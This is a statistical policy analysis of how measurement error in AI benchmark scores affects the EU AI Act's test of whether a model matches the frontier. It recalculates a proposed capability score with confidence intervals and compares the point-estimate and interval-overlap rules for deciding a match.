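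CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro added 95% intervals, but only for an overall capability score. CAISI calculates this score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A 400-point increase in the score multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27, V4 scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. V4 was clearly behind GPT-5.5, but its 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini has an interval of about ±54 if the errors are independent, which fits CAISI's description of the two scores as similar.

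CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, also gives a standard error for each benchmark. Doubling these ± figures makes them roughly comparable with the 95% intervals in the May table. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5. Without pairing, the 95% interval for the 4.1-point gap runs from −0.8 to +9.0, so the scores don't show which model is better. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1 ± 2.5, a gap more than seven times its standard error.

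Some of the printed errors appear to be too small. One math test has 30 problems, but its standard errors are those of 210 independent answers, which suggests that CAISI pooled seven runs. GPT-5.5 answered every problem correctly, and its printed error is zero. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, has 41 tasks with 16 possible achievements each. Its errors correspond to about 2,000 independent results, although achievements on the same task are closely related. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, which differs from the earlier figure of 21.4 ± 0.9 by more than twice the stated error.

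The joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute is more open about the small number of tasks when it reports the overall score. It explains that Kimi K3's interval is wider than other models' because the estimate is based only on ExploitBench. Its finding that Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the leading models is easy to accept, because the leaders achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

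CAISI's July results also show why "the frontier" may not be a single model. Mythos Preview led on five of the nine benchmarks and GPT-5.5 on the other four. Mythos Preview averaged 84.5% and GPT-5.5 averaged 82.2%, but taking the best score on each benchmark gives an average of 85.8%. Part of that excess reflects real differences in the models' strengths, and part is the winner's curse, the upward bias from picking the higher of two noisy scores on each benchmark. A regulator who used this composite as the reference could find that no existing model matches the frontier.

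NIST's 2026 guidance would make such reports easier to interpret, but it is voluntary. In January, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on choosing and running benchmarks and analysing and reporting the results. In February, Keller and colleagues published a more technical report recommending that evaluators state whether they are measuring benchmark or generalized accuracy and disclose their statistical assumptions. The assessment of GLM-5.2 labels its error bars as standard errors or 95% intervals but does not specify which kind of accuracy they refer to.

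### When the reference score is old

A regulator may have a precise score for a model that is no longer at the frontier. CAISI's scores suggest that the frontier rises by roughly 60 points a month. V4, which performed like GPT-5, scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released about eight months after GPT-5, scored 1260. At this rate, the frontier rises by 28 points, half the width of a typical interval, in about two weeks, and a two-month-old reference is more than 100 points too low. V4 would match a reference set by GPT-5 but fall far short of one set by GPT-5.5.

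The legal standard moves with the frontier, so the reference has to be current when the regulator makes the comparison. But replacing it whenever a model sets a new record brings back the winner's curse, because a lucky score remains the reference until another model beats it. CAISI's charts have a mild form of this problem. They count a model as part of the frontier if its estimated ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country, so a model can qualify through a lucky estimate. The trend line CAISI fits through these models averages out some of the luck, but it assumes steady progress and would be below the frontier after a sudden advance.

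Old scores also become harder to compare with new ones. Test questions may have leaked into the candidate's training data after the reference model's release, or the benchmark's makers may have repaired faulty tasks. As models improve, their scores cluster near 100%, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. In the July results, all five models scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA-Diamond, while their PortBench scores ranged from 42% to 80%.

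Retesting the reference model alongside the candidate solves the problem of changed tests, if the provider still offers the same version. Otherwise, item response theory can place models tested on partly different tasks on a common scale, if enough tasks and models overlap. CAISI's overall scale for July draws on 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including older ones that CAISI no longer uses for its main comparisons. A common scale depends on each task being equally difficult for old and new models, which is not true if newer models have seen the answers in training.

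## A proposed EU capability score, recalculated with its uncertainty

CAISI now reports an uncertainty interval with its overall capability score. A comparable score proposed for the AI Act does not include one, but the published data are detailed enough to calculate it.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) proposed the capability score in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, as one of six external studies that the Centre expects to inform work under the Act (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The paper does not state the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method would be a suitable tool under Article 51.

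Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their worked example of 33 models as a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks 31st because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on hard competition math, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That is almost certainly an error, perhaps because the researchers filled in a few missing scores with statistical estimates. The calculations below therefore show how precise such a score can be and are not an assessment of any of the models.

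### How the score works

The example uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question, and MATH-level-5 is the hardest tier of a set of competition problems. The full proposal adds two tests of agents.

To combine the benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues first put them on a common scale. From each score they subtract the benchmark's average over all the models, then divide by a measure of how widely the models' scores spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the four results that varies most from model to model. This sum captures 69% of the variation in the table, and they interpret it as general capability. Written in terms of the original scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, it is

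Score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25,

where P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-Diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

A regulator chooses a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The example uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which scores 0.993. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and suggest o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic references for July 2025.

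The weights in the printed formula are rounded enough to affect whether a model reaches the threshold of 0.993. With GPT-4o's own results (73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%), the formula gives 0.977, so a provider whose model had exactly the same results would calculate a score below the threshold. To avoid this, a regulator would have to publish the weights with more digits or calculate the threshold with the rounded weights.

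To save money, the proposal tests models in steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out and counts as not having high-impact capabilities. The next step has cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models take the other tests and receive an overall score. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe these percentages as illustrative.

The protocol sets the temperature to 1, prompts the model to reason before answering, and includes no worked examples. It requires one run of MMLU-Pro and the average of three runs of each of the other three benchmarks.

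### The missing error bar

The standard error of the overall score follows from those of the four benchmarks. Multiplying a benchmark's score by a weight multiplies its standard error by the same weight, so for independent errors

SE(score) = √( 2.60² × SE²(MMLU-Pro) + 3.27² × SE²(GPQA) + 2.30² × SE²(MATH) + 1.98² × SE²(HumanEval) ).

The calculation needs the number of questions on each benchmark. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests, lists 12,032 for MMLU-Pro and 164 for HumanEval. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives 198 for GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* gives 1,324. For GPT-4o, the formula for a percentage correct then yields:

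| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error, points | Weighted error | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 | 0.115 | 80.5% |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 | 0.032 | 6.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 | 0.046 | 12.8% |

The total standard error is 0.129, so GPT-4o's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.24. Four-fifths of the variance comes from the 198 GPQA questions, because GPQA has few questions and the largest weight. Its weight is largest because the method divides by the spread of the models' scores, which is smallest on GPQA. Each correct GPQA answer adds 0.0165 to the overall score, compared with 0.0002 for a correct MMLU-Pro answer.

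The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Each published score comes from a single run of the full benchmark. Nearly all the GPQA scores are whole multiples of 1/198, as single runs would produce, whereas averages of three runs would usually fall in between.
- The questions are independent draws from a larger pool, as the ability reading of "recorded" implies.
- Errors on different benchmarks are unrelated.
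- The weights are fixed, although the researchers estimated them from the same 33 models.
- There is no systematic error from prompts, grading or leaked questions.

It is doubtful that the questions in MMLU-Pro are independent, since they fall into 14 subjects in Mandujano Reyes's analysis. But even if the benchmark's standard error were three times as large, the total would rise only to 0.132. Treating the weights as fixed is also a reasonable approximation, because the ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed ten models at random and recalculated the weights.

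The last assumption is the least realistic. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributes the difference to evaluation settings. The EU study's table lists 56.1%. A ten-point difference on GPQA changes the overall score by 0.33, or about two and a half standard errors. A detailed protocol removes much of this disagreement, but not any error caused by the protocol.

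### Which models differ from GPT-4o

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scores 0.942, which is 0.051 below the threshold. It would have needed four more correct answers on GPQA to exceed the threshold.

GPT-4o's score is about as noisy as Mistral Large's, so without pairing, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.129² + 0.130²), or 0.18. A gap is significant at the 95% level only if it exceeds about 0.36. Five models score within about 0.36 of GPT-4o. The table gives each model's lead over GPT-4o, with a minus sign where it is behind.

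| Model | Score | Lead over GPT-4o | 95% interval, unpaired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.337 | +0.344 | −0.02 to +0.71 | +0.09 to +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | +0.115 | −0.25 to +0.48 | −0.14 to +0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | −0.051 | −0.41 to +0.31 | −0.31 to +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.798 | −0.195 | −0.55 to +0.16 | −0.45 to +0.06 |
| Nova Pro | 0.739 | −0.254 | −0.62 to +0.11 | −0.51 to +0.00 |

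The next model down, Llama 3.1 405B, scores 0.470 below GPT-4o, a statistically significant gap. The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons because a dispute would normally involve one candidate and one reference model.

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results on each benchmark, in line with Wang's measurements. The study publishes only percentages, which are not enough to calculate the actual correlations. At 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap to about 0.13. Gemini 1.5 Flash is then significantly ahead of GPT-4o, while the other four remain unresolved. Nova Pro's interval includes zero by only 0.004, and a correlation of 0.52 would exclude it.

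Treating GPT-4o's 0.993 as a fixed number, as under the hybrid reading of "recorded", has nearly the same effect. Only the candidate's error of about 0.13 then counts, and the same four models are too close to the threshold to classify at the 95% level.

More questions would eventually resolve the remaining cases, but Mistral Large's gap is very small. If the true gap is 0.051, a paired comparison would need about 50 times as many questions on every benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting it. GPQA alone would need nearly 10,000 graduate-level science questions.

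The two models are nevertheless easy to tell apart on individual benchmarks. GPT-4o leads by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro, which is 6.5 standard errors even without pairing, and Mistral Large leads by 8 points on MATH-level-5, which is 4.1 standard errors. These differences largely cancel in the overall score. Wang recommends expressing the gap on each benchmark in standard errors and checking whether the results agree before combining them. Here they disagree, so the order of the two models depends on how much weight the regulator gives math.

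### What three runs would change

The proposed protocol would reduce the error somewhat, because it averages three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. The reduction depends on how much of a single run's variance comes from differences between runs. Epoch AI's 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still left a standard error of about 3 points on GPQA, compared with 3.5 for a single run, so the choice of questions must account for much of the variance.

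A 40% share for run-to-run variance fits that result and Wang's finding that, on a set of math problems, run-to-run variation accounted for at least 80% of the variance in paired comparisons. If the share is 40% on all three repeated benchmarks, three runs lower GPT-4o's standard error from 0.129 to 0.11. Repetition helps more in paired comparisons, where the standard error of a gap between two models falls from 0.13 to 0.09. If the measured gaps stayed the same, GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro would be significantly behind GPT-4o, and only Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large would be unresolved.

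The software for this already exists. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its benchmark collection, Inspect Evals, already reports a standard error for GPQA (3.4 percentage points for GPT-5.1's score of 65.2%) and runs the test four times by default. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes unpaired and paired comparisons for the same collection. A regulator adopting the proposal could therefore require intervals, which would take almost no extra work to produce.

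Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some providers to underperform to stay below the threshold, and standard errors would also help detect this. They propose that if the authority gets a "substantially better" result with the methods the provider claims to have used, the authority's result should prevail. When both sides use the same 198 GPQA questions, the choice of questions cancels out, leaving only run-to-run variance. With three runs each and a score near 44%, the difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The authority could then treat a result more than 3.6 points above the provider's as unlikely to be luck.

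### Errors at the cut-offs

With 12,032 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so GPT-4o mini's 63.2% is clearly below the first cut-off. The stepwise procedure would exclude this model even though its overall score is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4o's.

The GPQA cut-off is much less reliable. A model with a true score of 43% is above the 40% line, but it fails if it gets 79 or fewer of the 198 questions right. It should average 85 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 7, so it fails about 20% of single runs. Averaging three runs lowers this to about 16%, again assuming that run-to-run variance is 40% of the total. If GPT-4o's true score is its measured 43.9%, the reference model would fail one in seven single-run tests.

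The wording does not make clear whether a model drops out if it misses either cut-off in the second step or only if it misses both. If missing one is enough, the cut-offs can change the outcome as well as save money. For example, a model could equal GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, get 60% on MATH-level-5 and get 39% on GPQA. The printed formula would give it 1.10, above GPT-4o's 0.977, but it would drop out before anyone calculated its overall score. Bad luck at a cut-off can therefore permanently exclude a model that belongs in the class. A regulator could limit this by dropping a model only if its whole confidence interval lies below the cut-off.

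The final step uses another small test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they think the full set is probably too expensive. A leaderboard at Princeton already uses such a subset, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. A model that solves half of 50 tasks has a standard error of 7.1 points, so its 95% interval is about 14 points either side. Wang's measurements imply a similar standard error. On the full benchmark, Wang finds a standard error of 2.2 points for one model and 1.9 for the paired difference between two. With a tenth of the tasks, these grow to 7.0 and 6.0 points, so one model would have to lead another by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Related tasks from the same repository could make the errors larger.

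If this subset entered the formula with the same weight as MATH-level-5, its error alone would be 0.16, more than the combined error of the four existing benchmarks. The actual weight would depend on a new analysis of all six benchmarks. Agents' coding ability is arguably more relevant to the risks behind the Act than answering exam questions, so leaving it out to keep the error small would be a poor solution. Testers could instead save money by using only 1,500 of the MMLU-Pro questions. This would raise the overall standard error only from 0.129 to 0.131, though it would make the first cut-off less precise.

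### What the robustness tests measure

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". They base this on tests in which they added random noise to the scores, removed benchmarks or removed models. After each change, they compared the new ranking of the 33 models with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical.

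In the noise test, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points to every benchmark score, and tau was 0.966. They describe even this amount as large. But errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark change the overall score by

0.025 × √( 2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98² ) = 0.129,

which is the same as the standard error of GPT-4o's score from a single run. The smallest perturbation in the test is therefore about as large as ordinary sampling error. It is too large for MMLU-Pro and too small for GPQA, but the total happens to agree.

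A tau of 0.966 means that 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models changed order. Most of the other pairs were too far apart to switch, because the scores range from −3.96 to 3.11. Classification depends only on how each model compares with GPT-4o, so only 32 of the pairs matter. If all nine reversals involved GPT-4o, nine models would cross the threshold and tau would still be 0.966.

If the published scores were the true ones, the threshold stayed at 0.993, and a new measurement had a standard error of 0.129, Mistral Large would score above the threshold 35% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B would score below it 19% of the time. At least one of the five models in the table of gaps would cross the threshold in about half of all repetitions. The legal status of the models nearest the threshold can therefore be quite uncertain even if the ranking as a whole is as stable as the study reports.

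Removing benchmarks raises a similar problem. Dropping any one of the four left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, which Hobbhahn and colleagues describe as almost no change in the ranking. But if the remaining weights stay the same, dropping any one of MMLU-Pro, GPQA or HumanEval puts Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o. It stays behind only when MATH-level-5 is dropped. Recalculating the weights might change some of these results, since two of the leads are below 0.02. A more useful robustness test would report how often each model crosses the cutoff.

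### Simplicity, cost and half-yearly updates

Hobbhahn and colleagues make a good practical case for the method. Developers usually run such benchmarks anyway, and a provider can calculate its own score by putting four numbers into a formula. Benchmark results also reflect the quality of the training data, which a count of computing operations misses. They suggest that a benchmark is too burdensome if it costs more than $1,000 or takes more than three days of one skilled person's time.

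The proposal also includes a simpler version, which may be just the average of the benchmark scores. GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large averages 63.5%, with an unpaired standard error of 1.6 points for the gap. This version is easier to explain, but it has the same difficulty separating the two models because GPQA still contributes over 60% of the variance.

Under the proposal, regulators would update the benchmarks, thresholds, models and instructions every six months. These updates matter because benchmarks like those in the example can become saturated or turn out to be flawed. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists top scores of 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, a range of about two questions. The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one point of the maximum. GPQA does not yet meet that rule unless the regulator lowers the maximum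 to allow for faulty questions, which the study permits. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

At each update, the regulator can also move the threshold to a score where measurement error is less likely to misclassify models. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the threshold to separate the least capable of the most advanced models from the most capable of the rest. In their example, GPT-4o's score is a poor threshold because other models score 0.05 below and 0.12 above it. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.337 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.779 is wider. If the threshold were halfway between them, each would have at most about a 5% chance of landing on the wrong side in a single new run. But that threshold would exclude GPT-4o, so the regulator would first need a policy reason to set the standard that high. New models may also soon fill the gap.

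## Match as a higher score or as overlapping intervals

A regulator comparing a candidate model's score with a reference model's needs a rule for what counts as a match. Under the point-estimate rule, the candidate matches if its score is at least as high as the reference model's. Under the overlap rule, it matches if the two models' 95% confidence intervals touch, or if its interval lies entirely above the reference model's. If the candidate answers 355 of 500 questions correctly and the reference model answers 365, the candidate fails the point-estimate rule but passes the overlap rule. It would pass the overlap rule even with 325 correct answers.

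The table compares how often each rule passes the candidate, given the two models' true scores. The reference model has a true score of 80%. Both models answer the same questions, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. With 198 questions and equally able models, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 2.8 points.

| Candidate's true shortfall | Point-estimate rule, 198 questions | Point-estimate rule, 2,000 questions | Overlap rule, 198 questions | Overlap rule, 2,000 questions |
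|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 point | 36% | 13% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 points | 15% | under 1% | 99.8% | 74% |
| 5 points | 5% | under 1% | 99% | 7% |
| 10 points | under 1% | under 1% | 74% | under 1% |

The point-estimate rule rejects most weaker models but also half of the equally able ones. The overlap rule accepts nearly every equally able model. On the shorter test, it also accepts a model ten points behind the frontier about three-quarters of the time.

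### Taking the higher score

Most people already read benchmark results by the point-estimate rule. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top score in bold without checking whether the lead is statistically significant. The rule requires nothing beyond the test itself, and a provider can check whether its model matches by comparing two scores. The rule also fits the score reading of "recorded", which treats the reference model's 73% as a fact.

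Going by the higher score produces the fewest mistakes about which of two models is better, if nothing else is known about them and wrongly including a model is as bad as wrongly excluding one. Anyone who wants to draw the line elsewhere has to explain why one of these mistakes is worse than the other.

The AI Act arguably supplies such an explanation. A model that equals the frontier belongs in the class, so failing it is a mistake, and the point-estimate rule fails about half of such models however long the test is. Exact ties help only slightly, because two equally able models get the same number of answers right about 7% of the time on 198 questions and about 2% of the time on 2,000. The law covers models that "match or exceed" the frontier, but almost every model that passes under this rule exceeds the reference score, so the word "match" has very little effect.

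Wrongly leaving a model out of the class exempts it from evaluation and incident reporting, while wrongly including one makes its provider pay for unnecessary work. The Act makes providers prove their case when they contest the compute presumption, which suggests that its drafters worried more about leaving models out.

In 2025, critics of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) objected that the same version of a model could get substantially different scores if its developer submitted it twice. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores fell within a reasonable confidence interval. That is a sensible answer for a leaderboard that publishes its intervals, but the point-estimate rule ignores them. Under that rule, an exact copy of the reference model, tested separately, would have only about an even chance of matching it.

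### Overlapping intervals can hide a significant difference

The overlap rule seems to solve this problem because it takes the uncertainty in both scores into account. It does so incorrectly. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds

1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂),

whereas the gap becomes statistically significant when it exceeds

1.96 × √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ ),

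where r is the correlation between the models' results. The two thresholds are equal only if r is −1, meaning that one model does well on exactly the questions where the other does badly. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, so r is usually positive and the second threshold is much lower.

With 198 questions and scores near 80%, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 11 points, or closer to 12 after accounting for the lower-scoring model's slightly wider interval. But a gap of 7.9 points is significant when the models answer different questions, and a gap of 5.6 points is significant in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5. When the gap is above the relevant threshold but the intervals still overlap, the overlap rule counts the candidate as a match despite good evidence that it is worse.

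In an example that Miller's paper uses for a different purpose, two fictional models score 65.5% and 63.0% on a math test with 5,000 questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their intervals overlap, running from 64.1% to 66.9% and from 61.6% to 64.4%. But the paired interval for the first model's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero.

*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van et al., 2026) tested 14 language models on writing unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works. It covered 25 settings, combining five programming languages with five ways of giving the model information about the surrounding code. The top model counted as statistically distinguishable if its interval did not overlap with the runner-up's, which happened in 10 of the 25 settings.

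They also ran McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the tasks where one model succeeded and the other failed. On Rust programming tasks where the models could see the whole file containing the code, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 21.2% (interval 18.6% to 23.8%) and GPT-5.2 on 17.9% (15.5% to 20.4%). The intervals overlap by almost two points, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.0013. In another Rust setting, where a search program picked out relevant code for the models, the intervals also overlapped and the p-value was 0.0024. A regulator using the overlap rule would have found a match in both settings, although McNemar's test showed a difference.

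Narrower intervals would make the visual check more accurate. If two models with similar standard errors answer different questions, their 83% intervals stop overlapping at about the point where the gap becomes significant at the usual 95% level. In a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5, the same is true of 67% intervals. But the correlation varies between pairs of models, so no single width works for every comparison. It is easier to calculate one interval for the gap and see whether it includes zero.

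### A worse test produces more matches

The overlap rule allows a larger gap between matching models when a test has fewer questions. At 80% accuracy, the largest gap allowed is about 11 points on 198 questions and 3.5 points on 2,000. Small tests of agents allow even larger gaps. The proposed EU capability score would use 50 coding tasks, and on a test of that size, a model that solves 13 tasks would match one that solves 25.

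This gives every interested party a reason to care about the length of the test. A company that wants to advertise a model as equal to the frontier benefits from a short test. A provider that wants to stay out of the systemic-risk class benefits from a long one, because it needs the intervals to separate. An authority that wanted to bring a model into the class could test it on fewer questions.

The choice of which errors to include has the same effect. With Messing's wider intervals for Terminal-Bench, for example, the four pairs of neighbouring models whose published intervals don't overlap would count as matches. An evaluator who accounts for more of the uncertainty will therefore find more matches under this rule, while one who wrongly treats repeated runs as new questions will find fewer.

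Test length also matters under the point-estimate rule, but its effect is less perverse. A longer test makes the rule more likely to reject a weaker model and accept a stronger one, while an equally able model's chance of passing stays at about half. Shortening the test cannot by itself make a weaker model more likely than not to pass.

A reasonable argument for the overlap rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the provider. If a model has passed the compute threshold and the law presumes that it belongs in the class, unclear data should not be enough to remove it. The rule also gives a provider that believes its model is behind the frontier a reason to pay for a larger test, which would improve the evidence available to everyone.

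But a regulator can place the burden of proof on the provider without using overlapping intervals. It could require the provider to show a significant gap in a paired comparison. With scores near 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the gap must be twice as large to separate the intervals as to be significant in a paired comparison, so the overlap rule requires about four times as many questions to prove the same shortfall. If only percentages and standard errors are available, the regulator can use the unpaired formula, which needs the same numbers as the overlap rule. The defence also fails when the Commission designates a model that the compute presumption does not cover. The Commission then has to make the case, and the overlap rule lets it succeed with very little evidence because imprecise scores are more likely to count as a match.

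### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A proper significance test avoids the overlap rule's arithmetic mistake, but a regulator could still go wrong by treating every non-significant gap as a match. The test assumes the models are equal and rejects that assumption only when the data are strong evidence against it, so a small sample can leave even a large gap non-significant.

In the 500-question example, the paired gap has a standard error of 2 points. The test finds no significant difference 95% of the time if the two models are equally able, and 83% of the time if the candidate is truly two points worse. This result is only 1.14 times as likely for an equal model as for one that is two points worse, so it is almost worthless as evidence for deciding which is the case. With 5,000 questions, the rates are 95% and about 12%, so the same result is about eight times as likely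 if the models are equal. The strength of "no significant difference" as evidence therefore depends on the number of questions, which the phrase doesn't include.

Comparisons between human and AI forecasters show how easily people can mistake an inconclusive result for a match. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots, which are AI systems that forecast without human help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Wilson concludes only that the sample does not provide enough evidence to confirm that the professionals were really ahead, although people commonly call such a result a statistical tie.

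The gap and the p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval for the professionals' lead runs from roughly −6 to +6.5. The summer data therefore rule out a lead as large as the 20 points the professionals held in the second quarter of 2025, but not a 5-point lead for either side.

The spring comparison is better evidence than the summer one that the two teams were close, although its measured gap was larger. Metaculus reported that the professionals led by 1.25 points in spring, with an interval from −2.4 to +4.9. The standard error was about 1.8 points. The summer result is compatible with a larger lead for the professionals, so someone who compared only the gaps, or only the p-values, would wrongly conclude that the case for equality had become stronger by summer.

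In the last quarter of 2024, according to Metaculus, the bots were 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead, so the gap was not significant. The gaps in the quarter before and the two quarters after were significant. If every non-significant gap counted as a tie, the bots would have been inferior in the third quarter of 2024, equal in the fourth, inferior again in early 2025 and equal again in 2026. The bots and the questions changed each season, but an unlucky sample explains the apparent tie in late 2024 much more simply than a brief rise in ability.

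Public discussion already uses the word "parity" this way. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, which is different from the probability that they are equally accurate.

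de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, repeated the finding in August and explained that parity meant "statistically indistinguishable". By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cited it in support of the statement that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top human performance.

Alexander may well be right, given other evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series, and Alexander cites the AI systems' results in a Metaculus tournament. Higher scores than the humans' are direct evidence that the systems are at least as able. The lack of a significant difference adds to that evidence only if the test was precise enough to detect a shortfall that matters, and the size of that shortfall must be set beforehand.

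### Why ties do not define a class

Equality carries over from one pair to the next: if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Statistical ties do not work this way. In XREPOTEST's results for the language Go, with only minimal information about the surrounding code, three models had these success rates:

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.8% | 22.7% to 29.0% |
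| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 23.7% | 20.5% to 26.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.3% | 16.4% to 22.2% |

Sonnet's interval overlaps with those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS, which do not overlap with each other. Sonnet therefore matches the frontier and GPT-OSS does not if GPT-5.2 is the reference, but all three match if the reference is Sonnet.

This would matter under the AI Act if a model that matches the frontier then counts as one of "the most advanced" models and can serve as a reference for the next candidate. With 198 questions and scores near 80%, each new match could score about 11 percentage points below its reference, so three successive matches could bring in a model more than 30 points behind the original reference, even if the rule was applied correctly each time.

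Better tests can detect smaller differences between models, but a model can still tie with two others that differ significantly from each other. In this example, McNemar's test separates Sonnet from GPT-OSS, with a p-value of 0.012, and leaves only GPT-5.2 and Sonnet tied. But if the threshold for significance is 5.6 points, a model scoring 76% ties with models scoring 80% and 72%, even though those two differ significantly.

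A regulator can prevent chains of matches by comparing every candidate with the same reference, chosen independently of earlier matches. Of two models that are tied with each other, one may then match the reference while the other does not, as happens with Sonnet and GPT-OSS when GPT-5.2 is the reference. Any cut-off has this problem, including the point-estimate rule. But the point-estimate rule puts all the models in a single order, so a candidate that scores at least as high as B also scores at least as high as every model B has matched.

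### How Arena ranks models

The best-known use of overlapping intervals is the vote-based leaderboard of LMArena, now called Arena. Under the original method, which dates from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so many models could share a rank. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the rankings from June 2025, lists at least four models in third place, with scores from 1422 to 1428. The interval of the lowest-scoring of the four extended up to 1426, and that of one of the highest-scoring extended down to 1425. If either interval had been two points shorter at that end, the lower-scoring model would have dropped out of third place.

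Arena has since replaced this with two figures. The raw rank orders the models by score, with no ties, which applies the point-estimate rule to a whole leaderboard. The rank spread, like Neuhof and Benjamini's ranges, gives the best and worst positions a model could have, but it treats one model as better than another only if their intervals do not overlap. Two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap.

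This definition of a tie is even looser than overlapping intervals. Suppose model A's interval runs from 1440 to 1450 and model B's from 1425 to 1435. With no other models on the leaderboard, A can only be first and B can only be second. If a third model, C, joins with few votes and an interval from 1420 to 1460, it could be above or below either of them, so A's spread becomes 1 to 2 and B's becomes 2 to 3. Both spreads include second place, so A and B are now tied, although their intervals are still five points apart.

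Showing both figures works well for a leaderboard, because readers see the estimated order and how uncertain it is. A regulator, however, needs a yes-or-no answer. If it defined a match as overlapping rank spreads, a candidate's status could change when an unrelated model with few votes joins the leaderboard.

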